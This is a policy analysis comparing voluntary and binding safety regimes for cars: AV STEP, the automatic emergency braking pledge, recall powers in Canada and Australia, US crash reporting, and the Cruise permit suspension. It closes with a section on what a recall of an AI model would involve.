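NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, citing its re-evaluation, the public comments, and progress on other initiatives. According to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA had wanted to oversee "a substantial volume" of driverless operations but concluded that few companies would take part. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, had warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most potential applicants. Another industry group, the ACES Mobility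 Coalition, complained that the proposal would add operating restrictions without meaningfully improving safety.

Safety groups disliked the programme for the opposite reason. The National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory because it did not think companies should run unproven technology on unpredictable public roads. Commenters also had concerns about the independent assessors and disagreed about how the programme should fit with state rules. NHTSA could therefore cite both sides in support of withdrawal, even though withdrawal reduced the oversight that safety groups wanted to strengthen.

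It is hard to know how much these comments mattered. Companies that want lighter obligations have a reason to say they won't join. The Trump administration had also announced its own plans for driverless cars in April 2025 and had done nothing to advance AV STEP, so Covington called the withdrawal unsurprising.

But the industry's prediction is believable, because the makers of most highly automated cars on the road so far did not need the main benefit that AV STEP offered. The Congressional Research Service notes that these cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so they already meet the federal standards.

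Companies that did need an exemption could also apply for one outside AV STEP, and NHTSA had been making that easier, which weakened the incentive to join. Suppose an exemption is worth $20 million to a company, and AV STEP guarantees one but costs $5 million in reporting. If there is no other route, joining leaves the company $15 million better off. If the ordinary route offers an 80% chance of the same exemption at almost no cost, joining adds only $4 million in expected value, which is less than the reporting costs, so the company will stay out.

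NHTSA used to attach conditions to ordinary exemptions only rarely, and those conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025 it has been able to issue an exemption with a separate "operational authorization", which it can revise as the driving system changes. NHTSA explains that a company might start with a small, low-speed service and later ask to expand it.

Amazon's Zoox needed this kind of exemption because its taxis have no manual controls. It asked to be exempted from parts of eight federal standards, and NHTSA had approved the request by the end of July 2026. Tesla took a different course with the Cybercab. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA quoted by Bode, thinks the agency is "super frustrated" with Tesla after making clear through the Zoox case that it expects developers to seek exemptions.

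NHTSA therefore has more control over a company that removes the steering wheel than over one that keeps it, even if their software is equally risky. This is an unintended result of standards that assume a human driver.

### The SELF DRIVE Act and the promised new rules

Congress could close that gap. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specifically for automated driving and let developers remove manual controls. It would also require developers to prepare a safety case, but critics object that developers would not have to submit it to NHTSA routinely.

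This would require more of companies than the present scheme but might make less information public. A proper safety case contains far more than a statement that the company has "considered" a subject, and writing one may lead engineers to discover a weakness before the car goes on the road. But nobody outside the company might see it until NHTSA asked, which would be most likely after a crash. If companies had to file each safety case before deployment, even confidentially, the agency would at least have a dated copy and the chance to read it before a crash.

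The SELF DRIVE Act looks unlikely to pass this year. In June 2026 Covington still listed it among the proposals before Congress, and many lawmakers hoped to attach vehicle safety measures to a large highway bill. The full House never voted on its version of the highway bill. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicts that Congress will instead extend the existing law and leave the negotiations to the next Congress, which convenes on 3 January 2027. If the SELF DRIVE Act has not passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

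In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy calls for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws, together with mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. The mandatory part is close to what the NTSB asked of Uber in 2019. Some states already require a risk-management plan before they allow tests. If the federal government overrode those requirements before its own were ready, companies would face less scrutiny in the meantime.

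NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026. By law, any resulting standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, so the agency will have to solve the measurement problem it cited in 2020. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, also promised new safety guidance that month to reflect advances since 2017, but by late June NHTSA had not said what the guidance would cover. The interim guidance NHTSA published in July is for companies applying for exemptions and does not replace the self-assessments.

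### What publication can do by itself

A published report is useful to outsiders only where it is specific. NHTSA's guidance suggests listing the types of road, geographic area, speeds and weather in which the system can operate. This "operational design domain" is probably the most useful to outsiders of the guidance's 12 subjects. If a company writes that its cars do not drive in snow, anyone who films one driving in a snowstorm has found a discrepancy. Outsiders can check specific claims in frontier AI developers' published safety frameworks in much the same way.

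An injured person's lawyer can quote a specific claim from a company's report, and a consumer protection agency may be able to act if the claim was false. Cautious companies may therefore write vaguer reports, which is easy to do because NHTSA accepts a simple acknowledgement and does not penalise companies for leaving out the details.

In theory, riders and city officials could also penalize companies that don't publish a report. If they assumed that such companies had something to hide, every company with a reasonable record would want to publish, and only those with the worst records would stay off the index. But people would have to know the index exists and care who is on it. Tesla put its taxis on the road in Austin without a listing, so it evidently did not think it needed one.

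NHTSA's index links to reports on other websites, so when a company closes or takes its page down, the link stops working. Uber's report, for example, is no longer available through the index, which lists only the company's name under the links that no longer work. NHTSA assumed that companies would want to update their reports but set no timetable for doing so, and the index does not show when each company filed. A company can therefore drop a claim without many people noticing. NHTSA could fix much of this without any new power over carmakers by keeping a dated copy of every version on its own site.

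## The carmakers' pledge on automatic emergency braking

In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to put automatic emergency braking on at least 95% of the light vehicles they made for the US market by the production year starting in September 2022. All 20 did so, although no law required it and they faced no penalty for failing. This is the most successful of the voluntary commitments on vehicle safety, but it set a low standard for braking, and the companies reported their own results.

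NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research and testing body funded by car insurers, organized the pledge. In September 2015 they asked carmakers to form a working group. Ten companies signed up that month and ten more in March 2016, and together they accounted for more than 99% of the US new-car market. NHTSA (2016) believed that 2025 was the earliest it could realistically bring in a binding rule. It estimated that the pledge would make automatic emergency braking standard three years sooner.

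### What the companies promised

Each company confirmed its own commitment in a letter, and NHTSA published the letters in *Docket Submission of Commitments to Advancing Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (Beuse, 2016). In nearly identical letters, Audi and BMW each commit "independently and voluntarily" to equipping 95% of the vehicles sold under their own brand with automatic emergency braking. Porsche also had its own target to meet, which it did not have under the European CO2 agreement.

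A company could leave some vehicles out of the count, including police cars, certain models close to a redesign or the end of production, and, for two more years, cars with manual gearboxes.

The letters also defined what counts as automatic emergency braking. The car had to warn the driver at least 2.4 seconds before a collision if the vehicle ahead was braking, and at least 2.0 seconds before if it was just moving more slowly. The pledge left out a third test in NHTSA's procedure, in which the vehicle ahead is stopped.

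To test the braking, testers drove the car at a stationary target at about 12 and 25 mph. The car passed if it slowed by at least 10 mph in one of the two tests, or by 5 mph in both, averaged over five runs. A car could pass by hitting the target at 15 mph instead of 25. That slowdown is still worthwhile, because crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the impact would have 64% less energy (1 − 15²/25²).

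Every October, each company would report in a public docket the share of its vehicles that qualified. NHTSA and IIHS would publish each company's results, and Consumer Reports, a non-profit that tests products for buyers, agreed to help monitor them.

### Seven years of results

About 30% of the companies' new vehicles had a qualifying system in the first reporting year, and about half did in the second. The table shows the percentage for nine of the 20 companies in each production year, which ends in August. The figures come from NHTSA up to 2019 and from IIHS after that.

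| Company | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Ford | 1 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler (later Stellantis) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
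| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |

Four companies had reached 95% by 2019, ten by 2020, 12 by 2021 and 15 by 2022. The last five reached it in the final year.

The pledge had no interim targets, so in 2020 outsiders could not easily tell whether a company at 14% was planning to comply late or not at all. They did know which companies were behind, however. In IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020), David Friedman of Consumer Reports singled out Fiat Chrysler and demanded that the laggards explain exactly how they would catch up. Fiat Chrysler, by then part of Stellantis, went from 14% to 96% in two years. Its engineers had presumably started work before Friedman complained, so his criticism can't explain all of the increase.

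A weakness of the pledge was that a company could stop reporting once it had reached the 95% target. Honda kept reporting after it met the target in 2021, and its next report showed a drop to 93%, which IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022) attributes to supply chain problems. BMW and Tesla filed nothing that year, so IIHS repeated their old figures, which would have hidden any decline.

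### Heavier vans and pickups

The companies had until the production year starting in September 2025 to deal with vehicles weighing between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds fully loaded, such as large pickups and delivery vans. Only five of them were still making such vehicles for the US market when the deadline came. Progress in this class was uneven:

| Company | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 0% | 100% | 100% |
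| Nissan | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Stellantis | 11% | 47% | 100% |
| Ford | 62% | 78% | No figure |
| General Motors | 0% | 6% | No figure |

On 2 December 2026, IIHS announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that the carmakers had met this deadline too. Stellantis was the last to finish. But according to IIHS, the pledge set no separate target for the heavier class. A company only needed to equip 95% of all the vehicles it made up to 10,000 pounds with automatic braking.

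This explains how General Motors could meet the later target in 2023, two years early, with automatic emergency braking on just 6% of its heavier vehicles. If 98% of a company's light vehicles and 6% of its heavier ones have the system, the overall share stays above 95% as long as the heavier ones are at most about 3% of production.

The companies probably promised more than this originally. The letters from Audi and BMW give the heavier class its own deadline, and NHTSA's 2016 fact sheet describes a commitment to make the brakes standard on "virtually all trucks" in that class. If so, General Motors may well have missed the target. In October 2026 it was still selling two cargo vans without automatic braking, the Chevrolet Express 2500 and the GMC Savana 2500, and vans of this size generally belong to the heavier class.

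The body that had helped arrange the pledge also interpreted it, and it chose the reading under which everyone had succeeded.

### Could anyone check the brakes?

Companies attested to the performance of their own systems, and they seem to have taken this seriously, since some left out cars that would have raised their figures. Jaguar Land Rover reported 0% for 2018 because it had not confirmed that its systems met the pledge's requirements, although Consumer Reports found automatic braking standard on 62% of its 2019 models. Volvo put automatic brakes on every car it sold in 2017 but did not count those without the required warning.

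IIHS also ran the braking test itself and published ratings, so a false claim about a popular model would have been risky. The production figures were harder for outsiders to verify, but buyers could look up which models had automatic emergency braking.

The bigger problem was that the test became too easy. By late 2022, most companies' standard systems were earning the top rating, and IIHS dropped the test from its award criteria because it no longer distinguished good systems from mediocre ones. Companies still had a year left to meet the pledge, which relied on the same test.

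IIHS brought in a harder version in 2024, with higher speeds and with a motorcycle and a semitrailer as well as a car. When IIHS (2026) put 11 work vans and heavy pickups through it, seven got the lowest rating, "poor". Two were the General Motors vans without automatic brakes. The Ram ProMaster 2500, a Stellantis van that does have them, was also rated poor. (Four of the 11 were pickups above 10,000 pounds, which the pledge does not cover.)

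### Why the companies complied

The pledge was only one of several pressures on carmakers, and the others might have been enough without it.

Safety ratings are probably the most important of these. IIHS gives its Top Safety Pick awards to cars that do well in its tests, and carmakers want the awards because buyers notice them. The pledge did not cover pedestrian detection, but IIHS required it for its awards. By December 2023, the basic automatic brakes on new cars typically detected pedestrians too, according to Consumer Reports in IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

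IIHS can also raise its requirements when carmakers catch up. It added a night-time pedestrian test for 2023 because most systems worked badly in the dark. It tightened the award criteria again for 2026, and 63 vehicles still qualified, up from 48 at the same point a year earlier. NHTSA's star ratings have changed more slowly. The agency had planned to add pedestrian braking and tougher braking criteria for 2026 models, but Shepardson of Reuters reported that it postponed them by a year after carmakers asked for a delay.

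IIHS did not run these tests on commercial vehicles until 2026, and progress was slowest on heavier vehicles. That fits the idea that ratings drove compliance, although the averaging rule also gave General Motors less reason to act.

Cost also matters, because many companies would have fitted the brakes without a pledge if the sensors were already becoming cheap. NHTSA estimated that the much stricter binding standard would cost $354 million a year, or about $24 a vehicle if Americans buy 15 million new vehicles annually. This is presumably the cost of upgrading systems that most cars already had, so it is weak evidence of what a first system cost in 2016. Consumer Reports found that six carmakers had made the brakes standard on every 2021 model, up from two the year before, and took this as a sign that customers were coming to expect them.

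The threat of regulation was weak at the start because NHTSA had said publicly that it could not act before 2025. In Segerson and Miceli's model, a weak threat leads to a modest promise, which is roughly what happened. The threat grew in November 2021, when Congress ordered NHTSA to write a standard. By then, 12 companies had met the pledge. The order might have encouraged the rest, but NHTSA did not propose the rule until 31 May 2023, three months before the pledge's final production year ended.

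The best evidence that the pledge itself had an effect is when the slower carmakers caught up. General Motors, Porsche, Maserati and Jaguar Land Rover had each fitted automatic emergency braking to between 70% and 75% of their lighter vehicles in 2022, and all reached 96–99% in the deadline year. Customer demand alone is unlikely to have brought four such different companies to that level in the same 12 months, though easing supply shortages may have helped. The figures for heavier vehicles also suggest that the pledge had an effect. Stellantis, which still needed to fit more brakes to meet the target, went from 47% to 100%, while General Motors, which had already met it, was still selling vans without them.

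Ratings and customers therefore probably account for most of the early progress, while the pledge probably got the slowest companies to finish on time. A pledge that does this is useful because ratings and customers have failed to get those companies to act.

### How many crashes did it prevent?

The totals that NHTSA and IIHS quote for crashes and injuries prevented by the pledge are forecasts. In 2016 IIHS expected the pledge to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries by 2025, assuming that automatic braking would cut rear-end crashes by 40%. By 2020 it had raised the forecast to 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries, based on research in which cars with both a warning and automatic braking had half as many rear-end crashes. It repeated those totals in 2022 and 2023.

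The estimate of how much the brakes reduce each car's risk of crashing is better supported, because the studies that the carmakers cited in their letters used police reports and insurance claims from cars already on the road, including cars in Britain and Sweden. It is much harder to know how many cars had the brakes because of the pledge. If half the cars with the brakes would have had them anyway, and the forecast does not already allow for this, the pledge would have prevented about 21,000 crashes instead of 42,000.

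### The binding standard

In May 2024 NHTSA issued the rule that Congress had ordered, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. It covers new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds and is far stricter than the pledge. According to the National Law Review, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

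To stop from 62 mph, a car must lose almost ten times as much kinetic energy as it does when slowing from 25 to 15 mph (62² = 3,844, compared with 25² − 15² = 400). It must also detect the obstacle from much further away.

NHTSA forecast that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. IIHS expected the pledge to prevent fewer than 24,000 injuries in total over about nine years, but that period includes years when few cars on the road had automatic emergency braking.

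Major carmakers originally had until September 2029 to comply with the rule. IIHS (2024), which had asked for parts of the rule, thought even this was unnecessarily long. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's trade group, and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider. In November 2024, NHTSA granted parts of their petitions but left the standard largely intact (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

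The Alliance argues that the 62 mph requirement is practically impossible to meet with available technology. It also expects compliant cars to brake unpredictably and confuse their drivers, according to *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters story carried by Boursorama. Since 2023, NHTSA has been investigating false braking in certain Freightliner trucks, some of which stopped completely in a traffic lane with nothing in front of them.

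On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The title of its press release describes the mandate as already extended, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency finalizes the change. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". CollisionWeek reports that NHTSA cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. In its notice, quoted in Land Line, NHTSA also worries that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles, which would then be illegal to sell.

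Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially confusing because the same department is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

NHTSA's test results are weaker evidence than they look. Many cars could not meet the standard in 2025, which is unsurprising because carmakers did not have to meet it then. The long lead time is meant to give companies time to develop what they do not yet have. But manufacturers design cars years before they sell them, so a company that is far behind at the end of 2026 may have trouble being ready by September 2029.

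### Early brakes or a low standard?

Supporters of the pledge can point out that all 20 companies had basic automatic brakes on nearly all their light vehicles by August 2023, six and possibly eight years before the binding deadline. A rule would probably have been slow. Congress ordered NHTSA to write 22 rules between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had issued six, all late, according to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*.

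But the six-year figure is too generous to the pledge. It comes from comparing a simple system with a demanding one, and NHTSA could have written an easier rule sooner. NTSB (2023) noted that it had been calling for mandatory automatic braking "for decades". The pledge may also have delayed the rule by making it seem less urgent. The carmakers' letters expressly left NHTSA free to pursue other measures, but the agency did not propose a standard until Congress told it to.

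Critics argue that without government regulation nobody can guarantee that the brakes work well. They are right that the pledge set a low minimum. It included no way to make the test harder as the technology improved, and a company that passed in 2019 had no further obligations under the pledge for its light vehicles.

But the minimum did not hold back better systems in most passenger cars, since carmakers kept improving them to win awards and satisfy buyers. The criticism is more convincing for work vans and heavy pickups, where ratings came late and some makers did little more than the pledge required. It also applies to driving at high speed and at night, where many new cars still perform poorly, according to NHTSA.

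## Recalls, crash reports and permits behind voluntary safety rules

Even if a regulator did not approve a product before sale, it can later order a recall, demand accident reports, or withdraw a company's permission to operate. If these powers work, the public depends less on whether a company keeps its voluntary promises.

Canada and Australia both left car recalls to the manufacturers until 2018. Canada's government had no power to order a repair, while Australia's had that power but had never used it on cars.

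### Canada before 2018

Canadian manufacturers used to decide for themselves whether to recall a car. From 2014 the transport minister could order a company to tell owners about a defect, but could not make it fix the defect. Marc Garneau, then the minister, told the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications (2016) that most Canadians were probably unaware of this. He said that if a company refused to repair a dangerous car, "there would be little that could be done".

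Canada's only formal penalty was criminal prosecution. Kim Benjamin, the official in charge of vehicle regulation, believed the government had tried it once or twice in the history of the law, and could not remember a case in the past decade. When a company was slow to warn the public, she said, "we can politely ask or we can ask sternly". Canada therefore had the persuasion at the bottom of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid and the prosecution at the top, but very little in between.

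Companies usually cooperated anyway. The Auditor General of Canada's *Oversight of Passenger Vehicle Safety* (2016) put the repair rate for recalled vehicles at about 78%, and Benjamin knew of only two or three disputes in the previous few years. In one, Transport Canada, the federal transport department, believed that a faulty vacuum pump made some Ford F-150 pickups take longer to stop, but Ford did not accept that this was a defect. A recall power matters most when a company disagrees like this, whether sincerely or because it is convenient.

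The audit also found that the department knew very little about what manufacturers were investigating. The department's work influenced 9% of recalls between 2010 and 2015, and it had received no complaints before about a third of recalls. Manufacturers had more information because they dealt with customers and paid for warranty repairs. They did not tell the department about their other internal safety investigations, and no law required them to.

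In 2004, General Motors began investigating an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position, which could affect the airbags. Transport Canada heard about the problem on 10 February 2014, the day the Canadian recalls of about 370,000 vehicles began. GM's Canadian subsidiary said it had learned of the issue only two months earlier, and the department found no evidence that the subsidiary had concealed anything. A recall power would have been little use to Transport Canada during those ten years, because it did not know about the defect.

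The ignition switch and Takata airbag recalls drew public attention to the gap between Canadian and American powers. A first bill to close that gap died when Parliament was dissolved in August 2015 (Lavoie and Sweeney, *Legislative Summary of Bill S-2*, 2016). The *Strengthening Motor Vehicle Safety for Canadians Act* (Government of Canada, 2018) finally became law on 1 March 2018.

The minister can now order a company to recall a vehicle, pay for the repairs, and fix new vehicles before selling them. According to Transport Canada's *New safety powers granted to protect Canadians from vehicle defects* (2018), the minister can also make a company run tests and hand over the results, which should help with the information problem. To protect companies, an order to correct a defect must be based on tests or other research, and the minister has to consult the company and let other interested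 parties comment.

The act also added civil fines of up to $200,000 a day for each violation, which supplied the missing middle level of the pyramid. Benjamin told the senators that she believed the American maximum was $105 million. At the top Canadian rate, fines for a single violation would take about 17 months to reach that amount, before adjusting for the exchange rate.

It is unclear whether the new power has raised repair rates. According to Global News (2023), the department's analysis found that about 6.6 million vehicles had an unresolved recall, a fifth of all those registered in 2019. That can't be compared directly with the earlier 78%, which was the share of recalled vehicles that owners had brought in for repair. But it suggests that many owners still don't respond to recalls, and an order to the manufacturer doesn't oblige them to.

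### Australia and the Takata airbags

Takata, one of the world's largest airbag makers, sold many airbags with a propellant that deteriorated as it absorbed moisture, especially in hot and humid places. In a crash, the propellant could then burn too fast and burst its metal casing, throwing fragments at the people in the car. The defect affected about 100 million vehicles worldwide.

Australian manufacturers handled the Takata airbag recall under a voluntary industry code. They had to send each owner at least three notices and give the government regular progress reports. The Department of Infrastructure and Regional Development's *Recall of vehicles in Australia fitted with Takata airbags* (2017) reported that about 850,000 of the 2.35 million recalled vehicles had been repaired by July 2017.

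The 36% rate was less bad than it looks, because the manufacturers had recalled most of those vehicles within the previous two years. Replacement parts were scarce and workshops lacked capacity. Some address records were inaccurate, and some owners ignored repeated letters, partly because they suspected the letters were marketing.

In April 2017 an airbag seriously injured a woman in Darwin, and in July another killed a man in Sydney. Both cars were already under voluntary recall. In September the Australian government published a draft compulsory recall notice under its existing consumer law. It issued the final notice on 28 February 2018, about seven months after the death. This was the country's first compulsory vehicle recall.

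The law allowed a compulsory recall only if the goods could cause injury in foreseeable use and at least one supplier had failed to take satisfactory action. In *Explanatory Statement*, the minister's account of the decision, Sukkar (2018) found that both conditions were met. The overall repair rate had reached 63%, but rates across nine suppliers ranged from 36% to 84%, and five were at 50% or less. Another 1.3 million affected vehicles were not under any current voluntary recall, although many suppliers had recalls under way or said they planned them.

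Australia's compulsory recall notice for Takata airbags required each supplier to account for every affected vehicle by the end of 2020. Suppliers had to repair the most dangerous airbags first and sometimes had to tow the car or lend the owner another one. A breach could cost a company up to A$1.1 million, and from July 2018 the government could name companies that were falling behind, according to the Daily Herald's *Takata air bag recall made compulsory for Australia vehicles*.

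| Date | Vehicles recalled | Vehicles repaired | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 (voluntary) | 168,000 | 45,000 | 27% |
| April 2016 (voluntary) | 1.1 million | 268,000 | 24% |
| July 2017 (voluntary) | 2.35 million | 850,000 | 36% |
| February 2018 (voluntary) | 2.7 million | 1.7 million | 63% |
| After the 2020 deadline (compulsory) | 3.06 million | 2.75 million | 90% |

The 99.9% completion rate in *Car manufacturers complete 99.9 per cent of Takata airbag recall*, a press release from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, includes 312,000 vehicles whose airbags were not replaced. About 118,000 of these had been written off or stolen, 95,000 had been unregistered for more than two years, and the owners of the other 99,000 could not be reached or did not respond. Excluding the first two groups, which were mostly off the road, the repair rate is about 96%.

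It is unclear how much of the improvement came from compulsion, because the voluntary recalls were already speeding up. Manufacturers repaired about 48,000 vehicles a month in the year to July 2017, and about 113,000 a month between then and the compulsory notice. More parts were becoming available, and the death in Sydney probably made owners take the letters more seriously. But the draft notice also came out during those months, so the threat of an order may have increased repairs before the order was issued, as Segerson and Miceli's model would predict.

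Compulsion was probably most useful for the slowest companies and for the last few hundred thousand cars. At the end of 2019, manufacturers had repaired 2.59 million vehicles and had 256,000 left, according to the ACCC's *More than 250,000 vehicles with defective Takata airbags remaining for replacement*. Under the voluntary code, a supplier could stop after sending its letters, but the compulsory notice required it to fix the car or satisfy the ACCC that it could not. State governments also imposed registration sanctions on cars that still had the faulty airbags.

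Canada may have done worse with Takata airbags even after it gained the power to order recalls. Bouchard's *40 Percent of Vehicles with Takata Airbags in Canada* cites Transport Canada as saying that over 40% of affected vehicles were still unrepaired. This is weak evidence because the article is undated and gets the start of the recall wrong, but it would fit the idea that the details of a recall order matter as much as the power to issue one.

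In September 2022, Mercedes-Benz became the first company penalised for breaching the Australian notice. It agreed to pay A$12.5 million because its statements to customers had not made clear how urgent the recall was, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *A dual first for the ACCC*. The company also gave the ACCC a court-enforceable undertaking to run a compliance programme. The penalty came four and a half years after the notice and nearly two years after the deadline for repairs, so it was more useful for warning other companies than for getting these airbags replaced.

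### Compulsory crash reports in the US

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has long been able to order recalls, but it has to find the defect first. The voluntary self-assessments for driverless cars are little help with this because they describe companies' plans and methods, not particular crashes.

In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order also covers level 2 driver-assistance systems, which the self-assessment scheme leaves out. According to the Congressional Research Service, a manufacturer must file a report if the technology was in use within 30 seconds of a crash.

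The 30-second window, in which a car at 60 mph travels half a mile, prevents companies from leaving out crashes in which their software handed control back to the driver just before impact. They could leave these out if the rule counted only systems that were on at the moment of impact.

NHTSA amended the order in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 changes gave companies more time to report some incidents and revised which ones they must report. Covington (2026) calls these changes modest and says they generally reduced the burden on companies. NHTSA is also working on a crash-reporting regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to drop than an order.

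The investigation of Avride's crashes in Texas shows how crash reports can help regulators find possible defects. A single crash during a lane change might be bad luck, but several crashes that raise doubts about the same few driving tasks suggest a software fault. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation, on 6 May 2026. If the case takes 18 months, the upper end of the usual range, it will run until November 2027.

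Crash reports show how many crashes a company had but not how many miles its cars drove, so a large, careful operator can look worse than a small, reckless one. A company whose cars constantly send it data will also learn of more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to call. The reports are better for finding patterns to investigate than for ranking companies by safety.

### Recalling software

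The definition of a defect in US law covers a car's "performance", so NHTSA can treat bad software as a defect even when every part works as designed.

In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. NHTSA was concerned that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive and prevent misuse. As a remedy, Tesla sent the cars a software update over the internet.

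An update of this kind avoids much of the trouble that Australia had with Takata, because the manufacturer does not need spare parts or workshop space and owners do not have to visit a dealer. Establishing that there is a defect can take many months, while the update itself may take days.

Software repairs are harder to verify than hardware repairs. A mechanic can see that a car has a new airbag, but a software update may fix the situations that engineers tested and leave similar ones unfixed. The Congressional Research Service notes that NHTSA has sometimes continued an investigation after a recall to check whether the remedy worked.

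Some companies recall software without prompting from NHTSA. A manufacturer that knows of a safety defect must by law report it, even though sending out the update quietly would be less embarrassing. The recall puts the defect on the public record, where other developers can learn from it and NHTSA can compare it with later crashes.

### Permits and the Cruise suspension

US states control driver licensing, traffic law and insurance, and many have used these powers to regulate driverless cars. By February 2026, 43 states had passed laws on automated vehicles. The laws vary widely in which kinds of operation they allow, whether they require a backup driver, and how a company gets a permit.

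A state cannot set its own standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. But federal standards contain little about driving software, so states have been able to decide who may operate it on their roads.

California used this power against Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

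Cruise's first public statements described the collision but left out the dragging. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits to run cars without a human driver. The department found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video. It paused its driverless service nationwide two days after the suspension. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

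Cruise needed the state's permission to operate, so it had to win back the department's confidence before it could resume. The state did not have to prove that a particular component was defective or work out a remedy. A company therefore has a strong reason to be candid with the authority that issues its permit, since an incomplete account can harm it more than the crash would have.

NHTSA's process took longer. In August 2024 Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 robotaxis to close a federal investigation into a different problem, which concerned braking.

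| Measure | How long it took | What it did to the company |
|---|---|---|
| California's suspension of Cruise | 22 days after the crash | Stopped its driverless service in the state |
| US defect investigation | Usually 4 to 18 months | Can lead to a recall |
| Australia's compulsory Takata recall | About 7 months after the death in Sydney | Made suppliers account for every affected vehicle |
| Australian penalty on Mercedes-Benz | 4½ years after the recall notice | Cost it A$12.5 million |

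The suspension was by far the fastest of these measures, and it hurt Cruise more than most fines would have. Its speed and severity are also the main argument against relying on permits alone. A regulator may hesitate to stop a whole service over a small fault, and if it acts on a mistaken first impression, the company loses its business while it argues its case. Recalls are slower partly because the company gets a hearing. A suspension also applies only in the state that issued the permit, although Cruise chose to stop everywhere.

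### What it would mean to recall an AI model

No US agency can order a developer to recall an AI model. If one could, the order's effect would depend mainly on where the model runs.

Most people use hosted models, which run on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. A developer can withdraw a hosted model from every user at once, while a car recall takes longer to reach every vehicle. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's export-control letter.

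Withdrawal is drastic, though, because other companies build products on these models and may have no replacement ready. A developer usually has milder options that, like Tesla's update, leave the product in use. It can block certain requests, restrict a dangerous capability to vetted customers, go back to an earlier version, or retrain the model.

The Tesla recall is also a useful precedent for what might count as a defect in an AI model. A model that helps someone break into a hospital's computers may be working as its developers trained it to, and the defect would be that its safeguards against misuse are too weak. No binding standard for AI models sets how strong those safeguards must be, so someone would still have to decide.

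Checking the remedy would be difficult as well. If a developer blocks one way of getting around a model's safeguards, a slightly reworded prompt may still work, and retraining can change the model's behaviour in unrelated areas. A regulator would need to test the repaired model or have an independent tester do so. It would also need evidence of the original problem, which is one reason some governments now require developers to report serious incidents.

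Canada's law is a possible model for a reasonable recall power. The minister can order tests, but can order a repair only with evidence and after hearing from the company. A hazard that could cause serious harm within hours might justify a temporary restriction before the hearing, but the developer should get the hearing soon afterwards.

None of this works for a model whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on. The developer has no list of owners to write to and no way to update their copies. It can take down its download page and ask other websites to remove theirs, but it cannot delete what people have already saved. The developer has the same problem if someone steals the weights of a hosted model.

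Even a high completion rate would not make a recall effective for a dangerous AI model that people have already downloaded. Each new airbag makes one car safer, so repairing 90% of the cars removes most of the danger. But if 10,000 people have downloaded a model that can help design a weapon and 99.9% of them delete it, ten people still have copies, and any of them can use the model or upload it again for everyone else.

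Recalling publicly released model weights could still reduce accidental harm. Most ordinary users don't want to run a faulty model, and many would switch to a corrected version if the developer published one and the main download sites removed the old one. The only reliable time to act against deliberate misuse is before the developer releases the weights.

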